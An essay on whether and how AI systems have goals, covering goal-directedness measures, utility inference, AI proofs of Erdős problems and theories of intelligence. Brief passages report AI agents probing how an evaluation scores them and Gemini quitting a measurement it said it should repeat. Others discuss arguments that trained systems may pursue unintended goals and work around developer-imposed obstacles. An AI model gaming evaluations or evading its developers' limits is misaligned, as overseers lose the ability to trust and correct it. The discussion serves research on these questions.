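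Finding a representation of G's position inside the model does not prove that the model has G as a goal. The prompt shows where G is, and any model that can use the prompt has to represent that information. A probe would presumably find G's position just as easily if the instructions were to avoid it. As with the structure called GOAL in an ordinary program, we need to know whether changing the representation changes the action.

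Arghal and colleagues tried this by running the model on one grid while replacing some of its internal numbers with those from a grid where A or G was somewhere else. Replacing the numbers at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer at once did change it, but that is close to showing the model the other grid. The information may be spread over many layers, as they suggest, which would explain why changing a single layer had no effect. For now, there is better evidence that an internal representation guides the move in Leela's chess network, where changing the numbers for one square in one layer often changed the move.

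### A mouse at a fork

Percentages of right moves are hard to compare, because they depend on how many moves were available and how many of them were right. MacDermott proposes a measure that accounts for this, based on how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than guessing does.

To calculate it, we first choose an outcome, such as getting the cheese. We write down a range of predictions for how the mouse will behave, from always making the worst choice for getting cheese, through choosing at random, to always making the best choice. Each prediction assumes a level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. We keep the one that best fits the actual mouse. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that prediction assigned to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for random guessing.

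Suppose the mouse comes to a fork with cheese at one of the two exits. Guessing gives each exit a probability of ½, and the logarithm of ½ to base 2 is −1. The scores, in bits, are:

| What the mouse does | Best prediction for the cheese side | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheese side | 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Takes it 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 |
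| Chooses at random | 0.5 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |

The second mouse gets much less than 80 per cent of the first mouse's score. We can't predict its choices with confidence, because a confident prediction scores very badly the one time in five that the mouse goes the other way.

With four possible moves, a single move can score at most 2 bits. In the mazes without loops, GPT-OSS-20B made the one right move about two thirds of the time. If we treat the three wrong moves as equally likely, it scored about 0.55 bits per move.

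The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that the system is pursuing the goal, not how much the mouse wants the cheese. A mouse that always takes the side without cheese also scores 1 bit, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is. (MacDermott notes that one could add a minus sign in such cases.) The score also falls when the goal gets easier. In a test on a small grid, enlarging the target area lowered the score of a program that always played perfectly, because more ways of moving would now have succeeded.

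### Unable or unwilling

A low score on that measure could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good at reaching it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

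In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by around 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated which two blocks it would choose if its estimates were off by the same amount as in that test.

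Suppose two random blocks would make a tower of 15 centimetres, and the simulation gives 17. If the model's towers average 16.5 centimetres, its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, as long as it measures as well in the larger task as it does when measuring is the only task.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built its towers without doing so.

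In a harder task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while one action in five went wrong at random. None did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at stacking blocks in a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the others on the larger task, so it got a lower score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. In one task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did worse than it could have.

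Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training favoured rather than being unwilling. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score may mean that the model has a second goal, not that it lacks purpose. Some failures may also come from poor planning, since in three of the four main tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. These models are now well out of date, so the study's method matters more than its ranking of them.

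### Agents and devices

Assuming that a system has a goal may predict its behaviour better than guessing but worse than a simple mechanical rule. A robot that turns right whenever it meets a wall might reach the exit of many mazes, but the turning rule would predict its moves better than the goal of reaching the exit. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanical rules.

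A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis was that the triangle was a device, following a rule that determined its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The other was that it was an agent, taking the shortest route to one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. The method starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, then calculates how likely the triangle's path would be under each and updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

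The likelihood for a device is an average over all possible rules, and there are more than 100 trillion of these even without counting errors. Averaging prevents the device hypothesis from being favored just because someone who has seen the path can find a rule that fits it.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as likely for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as likely for a device as for an agent. Even when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, its path still clearly indicated an agent, because few simple rules would have led it there at all.

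In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed direction and went to a different one. If an agent can have only one goal, this path looks more like a device's. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the agent hypothesis fit the path much better than the device hypothesis. Similarly, a model that goes to a useless key and then to G might look incompetent if we assume it has one goal, but quite efficient if we assume it has two.

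The result depends on which goals and rules are on the list. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. One could say that it wanted to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals on the list. The method also has to choose between two explanations even if both are poor. For example, it gave a triangle moving at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device.

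Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer and that something purely reactive can count as an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The method can therefore favour the agent description without showing that the network represents winning.

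### The empty maze, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use some odd cases to argue that no such score is objective. One is the maze without cheese, where a searching mouse and a strolling one both score zero on MacDermott's measure. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. But a zero correctly indicates that a mouse's choices give no evidence that it is after cheese, so the strolling mouse isn't wrongly assigned a goal. An observer could detect the search by measuring something the mouse can affect, such as how many corners it checks, or by putting some cheese back.

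They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. MacDermott's measure handles this case, since it always gives zero when a system can't affect the outcome. In a third case, the cheese is a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the measure may or may not handle this case, depending on how we set up the problem. If the goal is only that the mouse falls in, the score is zero, because the goal favours no move over any other. If it also matters how soon the mouse falls in, a mouse that takes the quickest way can get a positive score. Both results seem right.

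They suggest that the measure from Everitt and colleagues might handle such cases too, since it accounts for a stone's lack of ability. But in all three cases the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

The objection about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. It is also unclear whether someone granted the legal rights to some cheese has obtained it. One of MacDermott's own theorems makes the difficulty worse. Suppose the mouse's turns affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese. Getting the cheese then always scores at least as high on the measure as relieving hunger, even if the mouse cares only about its hunger.

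An experiment may still settle the matter. If we feed the mouse first and it ignores the cheese, it probably wanted the cheese to relieve its hunger. The turned grids and the useless key similarly tested whether GPT-OSS-20B's goal was "reach G" rather than "go right" or "collect keys". They didn't distinguish reaching G from following instructions, which the experimenters could test by leaving G where it is and telling the model to go somewhere else.

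Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MacDermott's measure treats the mouse as though nobody else were reacting to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may turn away to mislead the other. When we score that mouse alone, its bluff looks like a lack of interest. Game theory has ways to model both mice together, but the calculation grows very fast with the number of decisions.

They are no more hopeful about probes. Different systems may encode the same goal in quite different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and used another program to try to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance.

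That experiment is weak evidence against the grid study, because the study's probes read the activity of a single network and could learn how that network arranges its information. The yellow object is a more serious problem, because "goal" is the experimenters' label for the squares the probe picks out, and the model may represent G only as the location of a certain letter.

### Many utility functions for one path

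The problem of describing goals is part of a more general problem with utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much it is worth. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to work out such a function from behaviour. They noted that any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are worth the same.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't exclude such answers when we don't know how rational the agent is. A mouse that always goes to the side with the cheese may like cheese and choose well, hate cheese and always make the worst choice, or want nothing and be built to turn that way. None of these explanations is much more complicated than the others. We prefer the first because of other things we know, such as that mice eat cheese and that an animal that always chose what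 was worst for it would soon die.

Even if we assume that the system chooses perfectly, its utility function remains uncertain. Suppose one function subtracts 1 for every step to the exit, and another gives 1 for reaching the exit but multiplies this by 0.9 for every step. In any maze where each move has a fully predictable result, the shortest path scores highest under both functions, so we could not tell them apart however many runs we observed.

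The two functions favour different routes when the maze offers a choice between one that always takes 4 steps and one that takes either 1 step or 8, with equal chances. The uncertain route takes 4.5 steps on average, so the first function favours the safe one. On the second function, the safe route is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and the uncertain route (0.9 + 0.9⁸) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.665, so it favours the uncertain one. Two systems that behaved identically in every ordinary maze would therefore choose different routes here.

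Knowing the utility function still may not be enough to predict what a system will do, because that also depends on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can predict about an AI system in new surroundings. They assume that we know what it is trying to maximise, that it always makes the choice it considers best, and that it has correctly learned the effects of its choices in its original surroundings.

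Their main example is a system that chooses between two treatments for five equally common kinds of patient. Two of these kinds have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of the two, and treatment B cures both. Each treatment also cures one of the other three kinds. The system therefore prescribes B, which cures three of the five kinds, while A cures only two.

Suppose all the patients now start taking another drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the last three kinds respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. If the system expects A to cure none of these three kinds and B to cure two, it will keep prescribing B. If it expects A to cure all three and B to cure none, it will switch to A, because it would then expect A to cure four of the five kinds and B to cure two. Both sets of expectations fit everything the system has done so far.

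Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in changed conditions like these. Here, the observer compares the fewest cures that one treatment could produce, given the evidence so far, with the most that the other could produce. B will cure at least two kinds and A might cure four, so we can't rule out A. But suppose four of the five kinds had had good blood pressure from the start, and B cured all four and A none. With the new drug, B would then cure at least four kinds and A at most one, so we could be sure the system would not choose A.

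## AI systems that prove theorems and carry out long tasks

When a language model crosses a grid, the experimenters can compare each move with the shortest path, which they already know. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no known solution to compare with, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that passed this check for problems mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

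### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that lists them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test based on this list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose from the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026, and he picked 68 statements that he considered important and difficult.

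Each AI model had one attempt to prove or disprove each of the 68 statements in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could consult a stored collection of mathematics papers but not the internet. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 statements. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also disproved a third statement in the same run, but the disproof cost $405, which was over budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch first calculated Astra's spending using a cheaper model's prices and corrected the scores later.

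That third statement is problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ, or 8 out of 16 when *n* is 4. The second set lowers this to 7 out of 16. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small.

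Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. These don't count towards its score, but they show how much luck was involved.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Working time when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
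| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

Astra tried most of the other 63 problems two to five times each and solved none of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written by a model that the public could not use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some success on roughly 9 per cent of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

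The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one had a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. This is not an alarming number of corrections for new mathematics, but nobody had yet read most of the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of them had a proof in Lean.

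Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the problems, about a third, had Lean code at the time of the release. Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the code matched the original problems.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, with a written proof and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument.

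OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists checked that the Lean code stated the right problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

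Different people and programs therefore did different parts of the work.

| | Bloom's 68 statements | OpenAI's October release | Yang–Mills result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Bloom, mostly from Erdős's questions | OpenAI, possibly with the model's help | OpenAI, from a famous list |
| Who found the proof | Astra, for five of them in Epoch's attempts | An unreleased model | An unreleased model |
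| Who or what checked it | A program checked the proofs, and people the statements | Lean for under half, and mathematicians for some of the rest | Lean checked the proof, and five physicists the statement |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions in the October release, and suggested the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when a magazine asked, but it did say that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

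### What a checked proof settles

One could use these results to argue that the prover's purposes don't matter. A mathematical problem has a public success condition, a proof of the statement or of its negation. Lean checks a proof by rules that refer only to the proof. So if the code states the right problem and passes, the problem is solved, whether the prover was a person who wanted to solve it, a program that wanted nothing, or someone typing at random.

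This seems right, and Epoch took precautions to ensure it. A separate program, Comparator, checked proofs away from the model's own files. It accepted a proof only if the statement was identical to Epoch's copy and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The question AlphaEvolve tried to answer with its polygon is also on Bloom's list, as problem 97. That polygon would not have passed, because its distances were only nearly equal and "equal" in Lean means exactly equal.

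The check can't establish whether the code states the problem the mathematician had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several precise meanings. The system disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open. Lean can certify both proofs, but it can't determine which reading Erdős intended. To decide that, we have to consider Erdős's purpose in asking the question, rather than any purpose of the prover's.

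A checked proof also shows only that the problem is solved, not that whoever submitted the proof solved it.

### A guess, a copy and a method

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether Erdős was right about problem 1, and it comes up "wrong". That answer is correct, but nobody would say that the coin solved the problem. A coin gives no proof, so suppose instead that a program types random characters into Lean and one string happens to pass. With 50 keys, the chance of typing a particular proof of 200 characters is about 1 in 10³⁴⁰, and proofs of open problems are usually far longer. If it did happen, mathematicians would have a solution, but it would be odd to call the program good at mathematics, or even to say that it had worked anything out.

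A copied proof passes a check as easily as an original one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, according to a report on SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom, who runs a site listing the problems, didn't know about. He had listed the problems as open only because he knew of no solution. Finding the papers was a real problem, and GPT-5 solved it, but other people had solved the mathematical problems.

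Most cases are less clear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a known proof to combining known ideas in a new way, as much respectable mathematics does. When OpenAI announced another set of results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Two mathematicians also accused the company of using their data and ideas for Navier–Stokes, which it denied. Lean can't settle disputes like these, because it accepts any valid proof, regardless of where the ideas came from.

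Astra's five solutions are unlikely to be straightforward copies, because no proofs were known in August 2026 and the models had no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom also compared the repeated solutions and provisionally concluded that there were three different arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. A model reciting one stored text would presumably have given the same argument each time.

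Luck doesn't explain these successes either. If Astra had only a one in ten chance of disproving problem 74 on each attempt, its chance of succeeding all six times would be about one in a million. Its one success in three on problem 548 is much less impressive, but still far better than typing at random would achieve. Succeeding only sometimes still counts as solving a problem, as it does for a mathematician who proves one great theorem and never proves another.

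So the guess and the copy lack something that Astra's attempts have, but it doesn't seem to be purpose. A student who copies a proof may badly want to solve the problem, and so may someone who guesses, but wanting to solve it doesn't make the copy or the guess their own solution.

Understanding is a better candidate. OpenAI's release included a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found much of this proof unclear. But readers' difficulty with the proofs doesn't show what the model understood, because someone can understand a proof well and still write it badly.

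If the student who copied the proof comes to understand every line, she has learned some mathematics, but somebody else still solved the problem. Understanding matters more for what happens after the problem is solved. Bloom found that he could restate Astra's disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices, regular grids of points, which seemed more natural to him. Mathematicians may get more use from that restatement than from knowing that Erdős was wrong.

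Reliability, the remaining explanation, does account for both cases. The guesser would almost certainly fail on the next problem, and the copier would fail on any problem that nobody else had solved. A solver needs a method that can also work when there is no answer to copy. But reliability is only meaningful within some limit on time or money. The exhaustive British Museum algorithm would eventually find any proof that exists, but on a budget of $300 it would solve none of Bloom's problems.

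In principle, a system doesn't seem to need a purpose to solve problems reliably, since novelty search nearly always solved the hard maze without having the exit as a goal. It may still need one in practice if the problem is long enough.

### Tasks that keep going wrong

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made a similar argument in 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. By "wanting" he meant only that a system keeps steering towards some outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He made no claim about feelings or about what the system is like inside. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking as if it did.

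He argues that long real-world tasks run into problems nobody foresaw, so nobody can prepare a list of responses in advance. A system that still succeeds has to notice that its plan has failed and find another way to the same result, which is what he means by wanting the result. So on his view, being good at such tasks is more or less the same as wanting things.

Longer tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step goes right 98 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. A 50-step task then succeeds about 36 per cent of the time, but a 500-step task succeeds only about once in 24,000 attempts. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the 500-step task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

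Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer gives some support to Soares's argument, since its habit of switching between winning plans sometimes cost it the win.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that tenacity is better understood as a property of winning moves than of a mind. A chess program that defends its queen and exploits every weakness acts as if it wants to win, because those moves lead to winning. Developers who train AI systems to succeed at difficult tasks will therefore also train them, intentionally or not, to act as if they want things. They added that the systems may not end up wanting what their developers intended.

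One problem with the argument is that its first part is nearly true by definition. If wanting an outcome means reaching it despite obstacles, then systems that do this want those outcomes. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that if "wanting" means so little, language-model agents already want things. If a user asks a model to fix a program, and it tries a second repair when the first fails, it wants a working program in this sense. It doesn't follow that the model wants anything after the task is over, or that it would resist if the user changed the request.

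Soares's definition leads to a worrying conclusion only with a further claim about what training produces. He thinks it will produce a general skill at removing obstacles, which a system could also use against obstacles its developers put there deliberately. That could well be true, but it doesn't follow from his definition, because a system might learn to persist only within the limits of what someone has asked. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that it is a mistake to picture a network as having a separate goal inside it that training might set wrongly. In their view, describing a network's goal is a way of summarising its behaviour, and predicting that behaviour requires looking at what training rewards.

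Another reply is that the persistence doesn't have to belong to a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that people could carry out very large projects by combining many AI services, each with a limited task. A service that checks a factory's wiring doesn't need the goal of opening the factory. Soares could answer that something still has to notice when the parts don't fit together and reassign the work, but a manager, a committee or a fairly simple program could do that.

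Epoch's test shows how hard it can be to tell whether persistence comes from a model or its setup. Astra worked on problem 571 for 41 hours, which in a person would suggest great determination. But Epoch's setup keeps a model going until it has a verified proof or runs out of money or time. The setup also provides a to-do list, a memory that lasts through the attempt, and a way to hand parts of the work to other copies of the model. Some of the persistence came from this setup, but the model itself had to recognise that an approach was failing and think of a better one.

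The whole system had a regulated end, a verified proof, and quite probably a represented goal, since the model had access to the theorem's statement throughout. An interesting experiment would be to tell the model halfway through that someone had just published a proof. A mathematician might stop, or might carry on for the pleasure of it. If the model carried on, we would want to know whether it still had the goal or was continuing only because the loop kept running.

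### A system that explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to build intelligent AI without goals. One part of their "Scientist AI" produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose one theory, with a probability of 0.7, implies that a patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovering after a treatment, and another, with a probability of 0.3, implies a 20 per cent chance. The system calculates the overall chance of recovery as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Nothing in this calculation favours the patient's recovery, so if the data change and the result falls to 0.1, the system has no reason to act.

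Bengio and colleagues also don't want the system to imitate people, because it may pick up their goals. When it reads someone's claim that a treatment works, it should try to explain why the person made the claim. The person may have made it because the treatment works or because they sell the treatment.

Someone could easily make such a system part of an agent by asking it which of ten actions would be most likely to make a company rich, carrying out the best one and asking again. The goal would then come from the person, much as the checking of alternatives comes from the search around Leela's network. Bengio and colleagues accept that others could misuse their system. They also suggest using it to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, so that a guardrail can block the action if the risk is too high.

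The more basic worry is that a system with limited time can't consider every theory, so it has to choose what to compute. Gwern Branwen raised this objection to an earlier version of the idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that deciding which calculation to do, or which data to learn from, is itself choosing an action, and that systems that learn to choose well will do better than those that don't.

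Suppose the system currently gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and has time for only one of two further calculations. The first wouldn't change its answer, whatever the result. The second has a 60 per cent chance of raising the probability to 90 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it to 15 per cent. If the system then gives the likelier answer, it will be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent now. It should do the second calculation, and the only reason to do it is that it makes a correct answer more likely.

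That is instrumental behaviour, so it does involve a goal. But the goal is a more accurate answer to someone else's question, and the system gains nothing if the answer is "yes". This goal is much like one of GPS's subgoals, which disappear once the program has reached them. It becomes more dangerous if the system can also act outside its own calculations, such as by acquiring more computers or persuading the user to ask an easier question, because these actions could also make its answers more accurate. A prediction can even make itself true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads people to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues would deal with this last case by having the system answer as though its answer would have no effect.

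Their proposal therefore depends less on eliminating goals than on keeping the remaining ones separate from the world. It is unclear how well that works for very hard questions. Astra needed at least 27 hours to answer a single question, whether Erdős's conjecture about sums is true. To answer it, a system would need to try things, notice when they failed and try others, which Soares calls wanting. It could do all this without preferring that the conjecture be false.

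### Explaining agents by their motives

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explained AI agents' behaviour in one evaluation mainly by a motive, which was to learn how the evaluation scored them. Training might explain the same behaviour without a motive, again through Thorndike's law of effect. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores. Finding out what earns a high score tends to bring more reward, so agents that do it will do it more.

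But the same history would equally well explain an agent that had learned to look for the correct answers, or to explore its surroundings whenever it gets stuck, since training could have rewarded either. Attributing a motive to the agent gives a more specific prediction. If it is trying to learn how an evaluation scores it, it should stop looking once someone tells it. An agent that wants the answers should keep looking, and one that explores out of habit should carry on much as before. An experimenter could test this by giving some agents a full description of the scoring in advance and comparing them with agents that don't have it.

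The agents' written explanations of their choices are also useful evidence, but they don't replace such an experiment, because a model can write down a reason that played no part in its choice. If the experiment did support the motive, it would be evidence that the agent represents a goal, but not that the score matters to the agent the way food matters to a hungry rat.

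## Which accounts of intelligence need purposes

Whether a theorem prover needs a purpose to count as intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Some definitions require only a task and a way to score it, so the purpose can belong entirely to whoever set the task. Others require the solver to have purposes, and a few require those purposes to be its own.

### A task and a score

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, admitted in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971) that researchers still had no formal definition of intelligence. They had to define their field as "making computers solve problems that people are called intelligent for solving". Under this working definition, a program's aims don't matter, because the standard comes from what we already say about people.

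A good argument for leaving aims out of an account of intelligence is that the method a problem requires often doesn't depend on who is solving it. McCarthy's example was alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut Stockfish uses in its search. He thought good chess play required this shortcut or something equivalent, "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian".

McCarthy also supplied a counterexample to his own definition. He said it would be easy to write a program that ran mazes better than any rat or human, but that we would not regard it as especially intelligent because it would need few of the known mechanisms of thought. He was judging the program by how it worked rather than by whether it had a purpose. By 2004 he had added goals to his definition, calling intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

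Psychologists who test intelligence also set the tasks themselves. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe Alfred Binet's 1905 test, which had 30 short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. The tester compared a child's score with those of other children of the same age, and the results predicted fairly well how the child would do at school. The psychologist Edwin Boring later said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

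A test scores only the answers, but the person's aims still affect the result. A bright child who is bored or wants to annoy the tester will do badly. With people, testers can reduce this problem by explaining the task and asking them to try. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food. Legg and Hutter point out that the score then depends on both the rat's ability to solve the task and its ability to find out what the task is. A high score can mislead too. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with a separate algorithm for each common type of test question, which might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else.

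In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that deals with this case. Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) summarises it as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge can each solve 90 per cent of unfamiliar mazes, but one practised on 20 mazes and the other on two million. On Chollet's definition, the first program is more intelligent, even though the two are equally skilled. The computer with an algorithm for every question would get little credit for intelligence, because its programmers supplied the skill.

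Chollet's definition requires tasks with success conditions, since otherwise nothing would count as a skill, but the learner doesn't have to care about succeeding. The definition's weakness is that it measures only learning. A person with severe amnesia may retain almost nothing new and still reason through a hard puzzle, and it would be odd to say she did so without intelligence.

### Adding up rewards

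Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, animals and any possible machine. They compared many existing ones and condensed them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

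- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy. It gives the probability of each action after any history of events.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It gives the probability of each observation and each reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
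- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, which halves with every extra bit in the description. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones.

Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 1 bit and 3 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one scores

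1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475.

An agent that expects 0.5 and 0.9 scores

1/2 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.3625.

The second agent earns more reward in total, 1.4 compared with 1.1, but the first gets the higher score because the simple environment counts four times as much.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. The weights also depend on which computer runs the descriptions. If another computer reversed the two weights, the first agent would score 0.2125 and the second 0.5125. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change, though they expect the choice among simple computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also accept that nobody can calculate K exactly,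 so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

This calculation uses only the agent's actions and the rewards the environment gives, not the agent's own purposes. Legg and Hutter say that the agent, π, could be anything, even a program that produces the digits of √e. Such a program's output would not depend on its inputs, but it would still get a score because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.

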